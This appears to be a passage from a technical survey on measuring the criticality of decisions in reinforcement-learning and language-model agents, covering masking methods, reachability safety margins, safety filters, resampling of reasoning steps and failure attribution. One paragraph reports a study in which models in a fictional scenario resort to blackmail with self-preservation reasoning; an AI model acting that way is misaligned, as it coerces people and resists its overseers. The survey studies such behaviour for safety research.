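StateMask also changes many actions in the same run, but it can give a different result. If the robot starts equally often at each distance, the mask must keep the robot's own actions at distance 1. It can replace every action at distances 2 and 3, because the robot can fall only from distance 1. In a recorded episode that starts at distance 2, the robot walks to the wall and stays there, so StateMask scores every step as unimportant. Yet 20 random moves from that starting point would make the robot fall 88% of the time. The scores are reasonable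 if someone will take control at the edge, but they understate the risk of a fault that continues until the robot gets there.

Cheng and colleagues also acknowledge that the effects of good and bad decisions can cancel out. For example, the badly trained robot that goes Left at distance 1 has an average return of 66.7 if it starts equally often at each distance. If a mask replaces its moves at distances 1 and 2 with coin tosses, the expected return rises from 0 to about 33 from distance 1 and falls from 100 to about 67 from distance 2. The average stays at 66.7, even though the mask treats the two most dangerous positions as unimportant. A bonus for replacing actions may steer training away from this mask, but the difference in returns cannot reveal the error.

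### Using critical steps to improve an agent

*RICE* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2024) uses critical steps as starting points for further training. In some training rounds, the program plays an episode, uses a mask to find the most critical state and restarts the simulator there. In the others, it starts from the beginning. The agent also earns a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states.

They simplified the mask by assuming that one random action never improves the expected return, which means that one-step true criticality is never negative. The masked agent's expected return then cannot exceed the original agent's, so training can maximise the masked agent's return plus a bonus for each replaced action. This cut training time by about 17%, with similar fidelity scores. The assumption is questionable for an agent that still needs improvement, since the badly trained robot violates it at distance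 1. In the earlier StateMask experiments, a mask trained only to maximise return was also less faithful for poorly trained agents.

These experiments did include randomly chosen restart points, and critical states worked better than random ones in some tasks but made little difference in others. In simulated driving, the agent's score rose from 10.3 to 17.0 with restarts from critical states and to 11.7 with restarts from random ones. In Hopper, where a one-legged robot learns to hop, the scores were 3,664 and 3,649, a difference within the variation between runs.

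Restarting only from critical states, as StateMask had done, lowered the driving score to 7.6. The RICE paper attributes this to overfitting, meaning the agent learned to handle those states at the expense of the rest of the task. It adds that an agent may already have mastered a critical state, so practising it again would teach little.

*MAGIC-MASK* (Maliha and Hougen, 2025) extends StateMask to groups of agents that share information about the states where they have tried random actions. Randomising the critical steps reduced reward by 15% to 16% in four games, compared with about 12% for StateMask. This is weak evidence of progress because the text describes the reduction as the smallest of all the methods, while the table shows it as the largest, and several of the competitors' results are identical across different games. The paper also reports an average reward of 22.5 in Pong, although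 a standard game ends at 21 points.

### Importance in hindsight and risk at the time

A step's effect on the result can differ from how risky it was when taken. Suppose a self-driving car runs a red light and nothing is coming. If another car crosses 1% of the time and a crash loses 100 points, running the light had an expected loss of 1 point, even though it made no difference in hindsight. Now suppose a car stops to let out a passenger, drives on and is hit by a falling branch. Stopping decided the result, but it was not a risky choice at the time.

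*Causal Temporal Reasoning for Markov Decision Processes* (2022) gives a method for calculating importance in hindsight. The method infers which random events are consistent with the recorded episode, then calculates how the episode would have gone with the same events but a different action. True criticality measures the risk at the time of the decision, as long as the simulator draws new random events for each run. The two measures agree when both the game and the agent are deterministic, so most of the Atari experiments could not show a difference between them.

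StateMask can score a step before the agent acts, because its mask uses only the current state. The Deep State Identifier uses a whole recording, so later frames can influence the score of an earlier one. That is acceptable when reviewing an accident, but the analyst should also ask whether the information the agent had at the time could have supported a better choice. Saulières describes a method for such reviews, History eXplanation based on Predicates, which ranks past actions by their importance for any final outcome the user specifies, such as a crash.

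Records of human decisions can also make a helpful action look harmful. If doctors give a strong drug mainly to the sickest patients, many of those patients will have poor results even if the drug helps. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) expresses the relevant question as $\mathbb{E}[Y_x \mid x']$, the expected result of action $x$ in cases where the decision-maker was inclined to choose $x'$. Random replacement avoids this bias because chance determines which actions change, but nobody can randomise treatments that doctors have already given.

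*Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (Islam, 2026) uses records of this kind from hospitals and a tutoring system. The method gives each decision one score for its contribution to the outcome and another for its criticality, which it estimates by comparing expert and non-expert behaviour. Policies learned with both scores outperformed those from earlier methods. The criticality score may be inaccurate, because experts and non-experts may differ on decisions that hardly affect the outcome and make the same choice where a mistake would be disastrous.

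## Safety margins as distance from failure

Most of the measures so far are based on the agent's return. Control engineers usually use "safety margin" to mean how far a system is from failing. The two meanings can give different numbers for the same robot in the same position.

An engineer defines a failure set, which contains every state that counts as failure, such as a car touching a barrier or a drone hitting the ground. The signed distance, $g(s)$, is the distance from state $s$ to the nearest failure state. If the system has already failed, $g(s)$ is negative, and its size is the distance back to the nearest state outside the set. *The Safety Filter* (Hsu, Hu and Fisac, 2023) describes signed distance as a typical choice among functions that are negative only in the failure set. For a car-racing simulator, *Safety with Agency* (Oh, Lidard and colleagues, 2025) uses a "safety margin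 function" equal to the smaller of the signed distances to the edge of the track and to the nearest other car.

### The best distance the agent can keep

Signed distance describes only the present moment. Suppose a car is travelling at 30 metres per second towards a wall 50 metres away, with no room to steer round it. If the brakes reduce its speed by 7.5 metres per second every second, it needs $30^2/(2 \times 7.5) = 60$ metres to stop, so it is certain to crash even though its signed distance is still 50 metres.

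The reachability value accounts for this. It is the smallest signed distance over the whole future, assuming the best possible driving:

$$V_{\text{safe}}(s) = \max_{\pi}\ \min_{k \ge 0}\ g(s_{t+k}), \qquad s_t = s$$

If the wall were thick and did not slow the car, full braking would stop the car 10 metres past the wall's surface, so the value is −10. From 100 metres away, the value would be 40. A negative value means that no policy can prevent the failure. The definition comes from Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, a branch of control theory. *CrossSafe* (2026) uses the form given here for systems without random disturbances.

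Because the formula assumes the best policy, it does not predict what the agent will do. The car 100 metres from the wall has a value of 40 even if its driver is asleep. To judge a particular action, an engineer uses

$$Q_{\text{safe}}(s,a) = \min\{g(s),\ V_{\text{safe}}(s')\}$$

where $s'$ is the state that follows action $a$. On the walkway, the signed distance and the reachability value are both 1, 2 and 3 at distances 1, 2 and 3, because the robot can always walk away from the edge. Going Left at distance 1 has an action value of −1. A supervisor who checks this number gets a warning about the badly trained robot that goes Left there, whereas its true criticality at that point was −50.

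Calculating the value exactly usually requires a grid over all possible states, and the grid grows exponentially with the number of variables. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (Ganai, Gao and Herbert, 2024) puts the practical limit at about six variables. Because of this limit, *Bridging hamilton-jacobi safety analysis and reinforcement learning* (Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues, 2019) uses reinforcement learning to approximate the value, and later researchers applied this approach to much larger problems. Oh and colleagues trained a network that takes as input 133 numbers describing the car and its surroundings. The training took more than three weeks.

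They used it in a safety filter, a program that checks each proposed action and changes the unsafe ones. A "last-resort" filter leaves the driver alone until the value reaches 0 and then takes over completely. Their own filter makes the smallest change that satisfies

$$Q_{\text{safe}}(s,a) \ge \rho\, V_{\text{safe}}(s)$$

where $\rho$, between 0 and 1, limits how fast the margin can shrink. On the walkway, a filter with $\rho = 0.5$ blocks Left only at distance 1. With $\rho = 0.6$ it also blocks Left at distance 2, because the margin would fall from 2 to 1, below the limit of 1.2.

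In a study with 83 drivers, this filter intervened more often than the last-resort filter (30.3% versus 19.7% of the time), but its corrections were about 40% smaller on average. Drivers felt more in control with it and had significantly fewer failures than drivers without assistance. Both filters used the same learned value, so the differences between them came from how they acted on it.

### Time-to-collision

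A much simpler driving measure is time-to-collision, which *Modeling driver's evasive behavior during safety-critical lane changes* (2022) traces to Hayward in 1972. It is the time until two vehicles would collide if neither changed speed or course. For a car following another in the same lane,

$$\text{TTC} = \frac{d}{v - v_{\text{lead}}}$$

where $d$ is the gap between them, $v$ is the speed of the following car and $v_{\text{lead}}$ is the speed of the one in front. *A microsimulation approach for the impact assessment* (2020) counts anything below 1.5 seconds as a conflict that could lead to a crash, a threshold from a US Federal Highway Administration model.

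The car 50 metres from the wall has a time-to-collision of 1.7 seconds, so this threshold would not flag it even though it can no longer stop. A car 4 metres from a wall and approaching it at 3 metres per second has a time-to-collision of 1.3 seconds and would trigger a warning, but it could stop in 0.6 metres.

The main weakness of time to collision is that it does not detect the danger of a small gap that is not closing. If two cars are travelling 5 metres apart at 30 metres per second, the closing speed is 0, and they never collide if both hold their speed. *Beyond 1D and oversimplified kinematics* (2023) explains that the measure indicates no risk in this case. But if the car in front braked hard and the driver behind took one second to react, the second car would need a gap of 30 metres to avoid a collision, assuming equal brakes. *PRISMA* (2023) describes a 2017 measure that calculates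 this minimum gap from reaction time and braking strength.

### Learning the probability of a failure

Safety critics are networks that estimate how likely an action is to lead to a failure. *Recovery RL* (2020) trains one to estimate

$$Q_{\text{risk}}^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{k \ge 0} \gamma_{\text{risk}}^{k}\, c_{t+k} \,\middle|\, s_t = s,\ a_t = a\right]$$

where $c$ is 1 in a state that violates a safety constraint and 0 otherwise. The episode ends at the first violation, so without discounting the sum is the probability of ever violating the constraint. Discounting makes distant failures look unlikely. With $\gamma_{\text{risk}} = 0.95$, a certain failure 50 steps away scores only 0.08.

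The critic's estimates assume the agent will follow its own policy after this action. For the walkway robot that always goes Right, the undiscounted risk is 1 for going Left at distance 1 and 0 for everything else, so the critic, like the one-step measures, has difficulty distinguishing distances 2 and 3. It does identify the badly trained robot, because it estimates how likely a fall is under the policy rather than how much worse random actions would be.

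Hsu and colleagues point out that a critic trained only on whether failures occurred learns slowly and has to experience failures to learn. A critic trained on signed distance can also learn from near misses. Either critic may be wrong about unfamiliar situations. *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (2020) addresses this by training a critic to overestimate the probability of failure, which reduces false negatives but makes the agent more cautious than necessary.

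### Shields that explain what they block

At each step, a shield blocks actions whose risk is too high and permits the rest. It is often a huge lookup table, so a person may not understand why it blocked an action. In *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) generate explanations along with the shield.

They start with a model of the environment and a formal safety rule. The risk of an action is the probability of breaking the rule within a set number of steps if the agent takes that action and then behaves as safely as possible. An action is safe if its risk is no more than a threshold, $\epsilon$. This gives four kinds of state:

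- **Safe:** every action is safe.
- **Critical:** some actions are safe and others are not.
- **Dangerous:** no action is safe, but the agent has not yet broken the rule.
- **Unsafe:** the agent has already broken the rule.

These categories separate states where the choice of action matters from states where it may be too late, which a single risk score can't do. But the choice can still matter in a dangerous state. If the threshold is 7.5% and the available actions have risks of 8% and 100%, the state is dangerous, yet the choice between them matters a great deal. In dangerous states, the shield permits only the action with the lowest risk.

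The explanations have three levels. In one example, a car is at position 3, an obstacle is at position 7, and an operator asks why the car may not keep its speed. The first decision tree classifies the state as critical because the obstacle is between 3 and 10 metres away. The second shows that only braking is safe because the distance is less than 5 metres. The third shows that if the car kept its speed, it would reach position 5, and even if it then braked, it would hit the obstacle within two steps.

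Rieder and colleagues tested the method on a slippery grid with holes, a simulated highway and a taxiing aircraft. The trees were much smaller than the lookup tables:

| Task | Shield entries | Single tree | First-level tree | Average second-level tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway, two lanes, variable speed | 3,553 | 113 | 9 | 33 |
| Highway, three lanes, variable speed | 232,216 | 555 | 57 | 45.1 |
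| Aircraft taxiing | 1,105 | 39 | 21 | 6 |

The first-level trees classify every state in the model correctly, so they simplify the shield without misdescribing it. They rely partly on quantities that a person supplies, such as the distance to the nearest hole, and they were larger when holes covered 20% of the grid. Tree size was the only measure of how understandable they were. A tree with 57 nodes is far easier to inspect than a table with 232,216 entries, but a driver may still find it hard to follow. Rieder and colleagues leave a user study to future work.

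The trees explain why the shield blocked an action, but not why the agent chose it. They also require a correct model of the environment, which is realistic for a grid or a simplified highway but much less so for a busy city street.

### Testing risk explanations on people

Shefin, Le and colleagues (2025) tested the explanations from *xSRL* on people. Their system trains one critic to estimate future reward and another to estimate future risk. It groups similar states into the nodes of a graph, with arrows for the actions that lead from one group to another. Each node shows the average reward and risk estimates for its states. If a separate safety policy can override the agent, the arrows also show which policy usually made the decision.

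The study had 270 participants and used a task in which an agent must reach a goal without hitting obstacles. Participants saw the critics' estimates for individual states, a graph without the estimates, or the full xSRL graph. They then answered questions about what the agent would do in a high-risk state, why, and whether it would succeed. The scores below are for agents under attack, with and without a safety mechanism:

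| Explanation | Correct, unprotected agents | Correct, protected agents |
|---|---|---|
| Estimates only | 48.1% | 68.9% |
| Graph only | 60.4% | 73.7% |
| xSRL | 60.4% | 77.4% |

The graph clearly helped, but there is little evidence that adding risk estimates helped further. The estimates made no difference for unprotected agents, where a warning matters most. For protected agents, the gain was 3.7 percentage points, which could easily be due to chance because each score is based on about 270 answers. The paper also reports scores for each of the three safety mechanisms. For the graph alone, these average 64.5% instead of 73.7%, so at least one figure is wrong. If 64.5% is correct, the risk estimates helped considerably more.

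Participants also had to pick the safer of two agents. On average across the three safety mechanisms, 84% chose correctly with the graph alone, 81% with xSRL and 70% with the estimates alone.

The graph's risk estimates were rough. Shefin and colleagues compared them with those for the agent's actual behaviour and found normalised errors of 33% to 63%. The paper's introduction gives an error of less than 33.5%, but only one of the five agents had an error that low. Averaging over a group of states may partly explain the errors, since a group can contain both a harmless position and one right beside an obstacle.

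### Two margins on the walkway

To compare distance from failure with the number of random actions an agent can afford, it helps to express both as a number of mistakes. The worst-case count is the number of consecutive worst actions that the robot can survive, which on the walkway is the same as the slack that Zhou and colleagues measured:

| Measure | Distance 1 | Distance 2 | Distance 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
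| Reachability value | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Worst-case number of affordable mistakes | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Random-action margin, tolerance 20 | 0 | 1 | 4 |

The two counts of mistakes differ only at distance 3, because random moves to the left and right partly cancel out.

The worst-case count is the right number to show when the fault may persist or an attacker may control the agent. If the robot's control jams on Left, a supervisor who sees a margin of 4 will think she has time to spare, but the robot will fall on the third step. The count also helps a supervisor decide when to take over. For the car 100 metres from the wall, the equivalent is the time left to start braking. At a constant 30 metres per second, the car uses up its 40-metre margin in 1.3 seconds, so a supervisor who takes over has to start braking within that time.

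The random-action margin is more useful than the worst-case count when mistakes are occasional and independent, and the user can quantify the loss. For a game-playing agent that sometimes picks a wrong move, the worst-case count may be close to zero throughout the game and so not help the user decide which moments to review.

### Failure sets, worst cases and averages

A useful distance from failure requires a well-chosen failure set. Leaving the road is easy to define as failure, but a shipping agent whose delivery gets later with every detour has no obvious point of failure. A reward-based margin handles such gradual losses better. Different kinds of failure are also hard to combine into one distance. The aircraft in Rieder and colleagues' experiment must stay within 20 degrees of the right heading and 0.8 metres of the centreline, so someone has to decide how many degrees are equivalent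 to a metre. That choice affects the size of the margin but not whether it is positive.

Even a well-chosen failure set does not guarantee protection. *Physical AI* (2026) notes that a safety filter also needs up-to-date estimates of the state, enough time to act and failure modes sufficiently independent of the system it protects. A camera fault could otherwise mislead both the agent and the filter.

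Worst-case analysis can also be far too cautious. Suppose a gust of wind could push the walkway robot two steps towards the edge. Even if such a gust comes only once in a million steps, a worst-case calculation assumes that it comes at every step, so the robot eventually falls from any position and every reachability value is negative. Oh and colleagues met the same problem in racing. They did not train their filter against a hostile opponent because such an opponent could always swerve into the driver's car, so the filter would have had to prevent side-by-side racing.

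One remedy is to accept a small probability of failure. Hsu and colleagues consider this reasonable for a robot vacuum cleaner but warn that a probabilistic assessment may overlook important rare events in high-stakes uses such as driving. *Sampling-Based Safety Filter with Probabilistic Restrictiveness Guarantee* (2026) instead presents a filter designed to limit needless interventions by overriding the agent only when a safe course of action is unlikely to exist.

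Reward-based margins have the opposite problem, because they average gains and losses. Suppose a random action by a delivery drone saves time worth 5 points in 99% of cases and causes a crash that loses 400 points in the other 1%. The average is a gain of 0.95 points, so the action is within any tolerance. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation Constraints* (2023) makes a similar objection to limits on expected violations, which allow good steps to offset bad ones. A larger penalty for crashing would help, but enough small gains could still outweigh it.

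A sum of rewards can avoid this problem if it includes no gains that could offset a failure. *Unifying Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (Solanki, El-Hajj and colleagues, 2026) shows that an ordinary discounted sum can identify exactly which states lead to failure if the reward is 0 outside the failure set and negative inside it. A designer could calculate the random-action margin from a separate reward of this kind, with −1 for a failure and no discounting. The tolerance would then be an acceptable increase in the probability of failure.

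## Criticality when the agent is a language model

A language-model agent acts by writing text. An action may be a message to a customer, a step of private reasoning, or a tool call (a command that other software carries out, such as a search or a refund). There are too many possible texts to list and average over. A text chosen uniformly at random would be gibberish, which would do about equally badly at every step.

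Researchers therefore usually resample the step. They return the agent to the state just before it, let the same model write the step again several times, continue the run from each version, and compare the final success rates. This way, every alternative is something the agent might have done.

True criticality compares the policy with random actions, so it is always 0 if the random actions come from the policy itself. Resampling methods therefore instead measure how much the results vary between versions of a step, or how much one particular version changed the result.

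### A step with three candidate actions

Suppose an agent has to find an order in a database, and at one step the model writes three different queries. A researcher runs eight continuations from each query, and they succeed 8, 7 and 0 times. The success rates are 1, 0.875 and 0, with an average of 0.625. Their variance is

$$\frac{0.375^2 + 0.25^2 + 0.625^2}{3} \approx 0.198$$

which is a standard deviation of 0.44. If the three queries were equally good, with a true success rate of 62.5%, chance would produce a variance of only about 0.02 on average. The step is critical because the third query is much worse than the others. The difference between 8 and 7 means little, since a query that works seven times in eight has a 34% chance of succeeding in all eight runs.

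If each query had succeeded five times, the overall success rate would be the same, but the spread between queries would be 0. Events later in the run would have decided the result. A researcher who ran each query only once could see a mix of successes and failures in both cases.

Resampling covers only what the model is likely to write. If an agent would delete the wrong table in 1% of its attempts at a step, eight samples have a 92% chance of missing it.

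### CARL and the role of entropy

*CARL* defines the criticality of a state as the standard deviation of the final reward when the model resamples its action there:

$$C(s_t) = \mathrm{std}_{a \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s_t)}\left[R(s_t,a)\right]$$

$R(s_t,a)$ is the final reward if the agent takes action $a$ and then always writes the most likely next word. This removes most of the later randomness, so one continuation per action is enough. The drawback is that an agent in normal use does not always write the most likely word.

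The test used an agent that answers factual questions by searching and reading web pages. In over half of 294 states, resampling the action made almost no difference. In about 10%, the standard deviation was above 0.4, which for a reward of 0 or 1 means that between 20% and 80% of the sampled actions led to success. Choosing a search query or a page to open tended to matter more than summarising a page or writing the answer.

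Since this measurement takes many runs, *CARL* uses entropy as a proxy. It samples several actions and averages their negative log-probability per token (a word or part of one). High-criticality states tended to have higher entropy, but the proxy is imperfect. The effect size implies that a high-criticality state has higher entropy than a lower-criticality one in about 71% of pairs.

Huang and colleagues used the opposite rule, that low entropy marks a critical state. Both rules can hold. Huang's agents were trained with a bonus for randomness, so they were decisive only where a random action would lead to a worse result. *CARL* measures how much variation in the agent's own actions affects the result. An agent that always writes the same action has an entropy of 0 and, by *CARL*'s definition, a criticality of 0.

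An agent might always make a backup before it changes a database. Huang's rule would rightly flag this step, because skipping the backup could be disastrous. But resampling produces a backup every time, so *CARL* gives the step a score of 0. That score is reasonable for training, because an agent cannot learn from differences between actions if it never varies them. If a fault could make the agent skip the backup, though, the score is a false negative for supervision.

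*CARL* was designed for training. It builds on GRPO, the standard method, which gives every action in a run the same credit, based on how the run's reward compares with those of other runs on the same question. *CARL* instead grows a tree of runs, branching from the states it has explored least relative to their entropy. It credits each action with the change in expected reward that the action causes, and trains the model only on states where the model tried more than one action.

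With a 4-billion-parameter model allowed up to 32 actions, the average F1 score over seven question sets was 59.2, compared with 57.4 for GRPO. The model learned from 72% fewer actions, although it generated 23% more. With a limit of 10 actions, the score was 58.4. Branching at random lowered it to 56.2, and giving each action the run's final reward lowered it to 52.9. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from crediting actions individually, and less from using entropy to find critical states.

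### Separating an action's effect from later chance

*Critical-State RL* also looks for the steps worth training on, but it has a stricter definition. It starts from a local reward, which scores one step or a short stretch after it. A state is critical for a given model if three conditions hold:

- The local reward captures everything about the action that affects the success of the whole task.
- The best action has a higher expected local reward than the average under a reference policy, by some minimum amount.
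- The actions that the model samples differ in their expected local reward.

The third condition calls for the procedure in the database example, which tries several actions, runs several continuations of each, and corrects for the spread that chance would produce. An early experiment with the model Gemma shows why. The agent lacked a tool that would become available on the next turn. In one group of runs, it correctly declined to act every time, yet some runs received a reward of 1 and others 0. A method that selected turns only by mixed rewards would have chosen this one for training, although the agent had behaved the same way in every run.

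The main test used two kinds of task in which something is missing at first, either a tool or a detail such as a date. For each kind, the method chose between the turn before the missing item arrives and the turn after. Gemma was then trained on each turn separately:

| Missing item | Turn trained | Variance between actions | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool | After it arrives (chosen) | 0.027 | 14.0% | 28.3% |
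| Tool | Before it arrives | 0.010 | 14.0% | 9.5% |
| Detail | Before it arrives (chosen) | 0.036 | 43.5% | 47.3% |
| Detail | After it arrives | 0.000 | 43.5% | 44.5% |

The result for missing tools is convincing. The result for missing details is weaker, because the two trained models differ by fewer than six of the 200 test items. The method also made only two choices, and a coin toss would get both right a quarter of the time. Training on the turn before the tool arrives made Gemma worse but improved a second model, Nemotron, by 4.4 points on the missing-tool task. So the critical step can depend on the model as well as the task.

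### Estimating an action's effect from written feedback

Resampling needs many runs. *Retrospective In-Context Learning for Temporal Credit Assignment with Large Language Models* (2026) tries to manage with fewer by using what a language model already knows. It describes critical states as those where the agent's decisions significantly influence the expected return. After a run, a second model reads what happened from a given state onwards and writes advice for that state. The method adds the advice to the agent's prompt and checks how the probability of each action changes:

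$$A(s,a) \approx \beta\left[\log\frac{\pi'(a \mid s)}{\pi_0(a \mid s)} + \log Z(s)\right]$$

$A$ is the advantage of the action, $\pi_0$ and $\pi'$ are the policies without and with the advice, and $\beta$ is a scaling constant. $Z(s)$ is the same for every action in a state, so it does not affect the gaps between the actions' advantages. Suppose the advice raises the probability of going left to fetch a key from 0.25 to 0.75 and lowers the probability of going right from 0.75 to 0.25. The log ratios are 1.1 and −1.1. The gap between them is large, so the choice appears to matter. If the advice changes neither probability, the gap is 0.

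The paper proves that for any two policies, some reward function makes this relationship hold. This guarantee is weak because that function may not be the reward for the actual task. The quality of the estimate depends on the advice.

In a small corridor with a key at one end and a door at the other, where the exact advantages are known, the method estimated them as accurately from about 10 runs as ordinary simulation did from about 1,000. But a language model needs little experience of the task to know that keys open doors, so the saving may be much smaller in an unfamiliar task. When used for training in four larger grid-world tasks, the method needed about a tenth as many steps as a standard algorithm with a similar-sized model. It requires a list of possible actions, which is easier to provide for a grid world than for an agent that writes emails.

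### Which reasoning steps change the answer

Many language models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and researchers have resampled its individual sentences. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, ran 100 continuations from each sentence in 20 solutions to hard mathematics problems. They measured the importance of sentence $S_i$ as

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left[\,p(A' \mid T_i \not\approx S_i)\ \|\ p(A)\,\right]$$

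Here $p(A)$ is the distribution of final answers with the original sentence, $S_i$, and $p(A')$ is the distribution when the model replaces it with a different sentence, $T_i$. The KL divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, is 0 when the two distributions are the same. The condition $T_i \not\approx S_i$ excludes replacements with nearly the same meaning as the original.

When Bogdan and colleagues measured influence by resampling, sentences that made a plan or reconsidered an earlier step had more influence than calculations. When they instead made the model answer immediately after each sentence, calculations looked most important. Resampling gives calculations less weight because the plan had often already determined which ones the model would do.

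A model may also restate an idea after a researcher removes it. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) resampled until the idea no longer returned and counted the attempts. In a fictional scenario where models sometimes resort to blackmail, sentences about self-preservation disappeared after one to four attempts, and removing them hardly affected the rate of blackmail. Sentences about planning the blackmail had more effect. A person who read only the text might well have picked out the self-preservation sentences as the important ones.

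They also compared resampling with inserting sentences written by a person or another model, such as doubts or ethical concerns. The inserted sentences usually had little effect on the outcome, while similar sentences sampled from the model sometimes eliminated the blackmail. This supports sampling alternatives from the model, since text that does not fit its reasoning may not influence it.

Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, used advantage instead of KL divergence because advantage shows whether a step made the final answer more or less likely. They ran 50 continuations from each step and called a step consequential if it very probably changed the chance of that answer by more than 10 percentage points. In the small model they studied most closely, only about 2% of steps were consequential. In one solution, the model wrote two sentences questioning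 whether there was an error in the set-up. One had no effect on the chance of reaching the final answer, and the other raised it from 52% to 94%.

Language models that read the reasoning could not reliably identify these steps. On a score adjusted for how rare the steps are, the best model not trained for the task reached about a ninth of the maximum that measurement noise allows. Models trained for the task reached about half of that maximum when the final answer was wrong, but only 10% to 20% when it was right.

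Like *CARL*'s measure, advantage can miss necessary steps. Du and colleagues point out that a logically necessary calculation can have an advantage of 0 because the model would have done it anyway.

### Finding the decisive error in a failed run

Most work on agent logs starts from a failure and looks for the step that caused it. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) defines the decisive error as the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned failure into success. For its Who&When dataset, three experts labelled 184 logs from teams of language-model agents. The best automatic method found the exact step in 14.2% of the logs.

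Accuracy has since risen a good deal. *FALAT* (2026) reports 46.0% on logs from automatically designed teams and 29.1% on logs from a hand-designed team. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that builds a graph of how later steps use earlier ones and traces errors along it. By October 2026, this method had found the exact step in 52.7% of all the logs and come within three steps in 71.7%. It reached 80.3% on a sample from a newer dataset, Who&When Pro, but researchers deliberately inserted the errors in those logs, which may make them easier to spot. On another set of failures, *CatchBench* (2026) reports 45.2% for GPT-5.5 reading the whole log, and newer models still missed about half.

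These percentages depend heavily on the test. According to *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026), a rule that always blames the last step is right 88% and 96% of the time on two sets of customer-service runs. The labels are also debatable. Zhang's experts were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels, and *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) introduces a set of 289 expert-labelled logs in which one failure can have several accepted explanations.

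A decisive error can occur in a state that isn't critical. Suppose the walkway robot starts at distance 3 and goes Left three times. Correcting the first move would have saved it, so the first move is the decisive error. But the one-step criticality before that move was 0, because the robot could still have recovered afterwards, and the criticality became high only before the third move. The labelling instructions in *SearchAuditor* (2026) explicitly allow a step to be decisive even if recovery was still possible. An engineer fixing the agent may prefer to know the first move, while a supervisor looking for the last chance to step in needs the third.

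*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) avoids labels by testing each diagnosis. A model reads a failed run from a simulated online shop and proposes one replacement action at one step. A program restores the shop to that point, carries out the replacement and lets the original agent finish. It does this five times with the replacement and five times with the agent's original action. The score is the difference between the two success rates, which estimates the gap between the two action values.

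The comparison runs matter because an agent may do better on a second try. When a program restarted failed runs at a random step and kept the original action, 27.7% of them succeeded. After subtracting these recoveries, the best of 13 models, Grok 4.7, raised the success rate by 51 percentage points across 62 failures. The differences between models were too small to rank them reliably, and five of the failures could not be repaired by any of the 13.

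In one run, the agent had paid a customer compensation but sent an incomplete email. Seven models rewrote the email at step 43, and the agent then succeeded in all five continuations, compared with one in five when it sent the original. Another model changed the refund one step earlier, and the agent then failed all five times, though it succeeded in three of five with the original refund. Changes at adjacent steps can have opposite effects, but five runs are too few to measure the difference precisely.

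Some models find errors more easily after a run than during it. GPT-6.1 Sol raised success by 45 points when it could read the whole failed run, but by 31 points on the same runs when it had to decide during the run whether to replace an action.

### What a safety margin would need

None of these methods gives a safety margin. Resampling alone cannot provide one, because actions sampled from the agent's own policy cause no expected loss, so the margin would always be the whole remaining run. A margin requires realistic mistakes from another source, such as the errors inserted in Who&When Pro or faults recorded in earlier use.

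The environment must also be restorable. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, show how a restoration can fail unnoticed. They saved 24 states of a test environment with random tool failures. The restored copies always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 states when tools failed 5% of the time and in 20 states when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved states had left out the position in the random number sequence. When the researchers saved that too, all 24 matched the original run.

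Such differences do not harm an average over many continuations, as long as tools fail at the right rate. They matter more when an analyst claims that one step decided the outcome of a particular run. The problem is larger outside a test environment, because a program can copy a folder of files but cannot restore a live website or undo an email that a customer has read.

A tolerance also needs an agreed unit of loss. Most of these tests score only success or failure. The unusually thorough checker in *ReplayRCA* compares every refund to the cent, but it counts a refund that is one cent short and a large payment to the wrong customer as one failure each. A user who accepts a 5-point drop in the success rate has not said how much money she is willing to lose. A checker that tests only the requested result is worse, because it would count a run as a success even if the agent also deleted unrelated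 files.

A safety margin assumes that the agent can limit the damage from a few mistakes by going back to its policy, but this may not be true of deletions and payments. If one plausible mistake would destroy the only copy of a file, the margin should be 0, however well the agent works afterwards.

A usable margin for these agents would probably have to treat reversible and irreversible mistakes separately. It could count how many reversible mistakes the agent can safely make, and flag every step where a single action could do permanent harm. *ReplayRCA* already marks such steps by type, pausing its live supervisor before each refund, cancellation, email or stock adjustment. The type alone does not show how serious a mistake would be, since a duplicate email is as irreversible as a large payment. Each flag would also need an estimate of the possible loss before anyone could decide which actions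 require a person's permission.

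## How criticality differs from feature importance

A criticality flag on a refund can alert a supervisor that a mistake there could be expensive, but it does not show which part of the customer's message led the agent to issue the refund. Feature importance scores are meant to show this by rating how much each part of the input influenced an output. For an agent, that output is normally the chosen action or the estimated state value at one moment.

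### Gradients, blurring and masks

The importance scores that take the least computation come from gradients. A gradient measures how fast an output changes when one number in the input changes slightly, and a single backward pass through the network gives one for every pixel. The Enduro maps described earlier for the two-branch network were gradient maps. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, found such maps hard to interpret, because the pixel changes that affect an output most may not look like anything that can happen in the game.

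They blurred a small region of the latest frame instead and measured how much the network's output changed:

$$S_\pi(i,j) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left\| \pi_u(I) - \pi_u(I'_{ij}) \right\|^2$$

Here $I$ is the sequence of frames so far, $I'_{ij}$ is the same sequence with the latest frame blurred around pixel $(i,j)$, and $\pi_u$ is the list of numbers that the network converts into action probabilities. Blurring the ball in Pong, for example, makes its position less certain. Greydanus and colleagues repeated this at every fifth pixel in each direction, which takes 256 blurred copies of an 80-by-80 image. They made a separate map for the state value by replacing $\pi_u$ with the value estimate.

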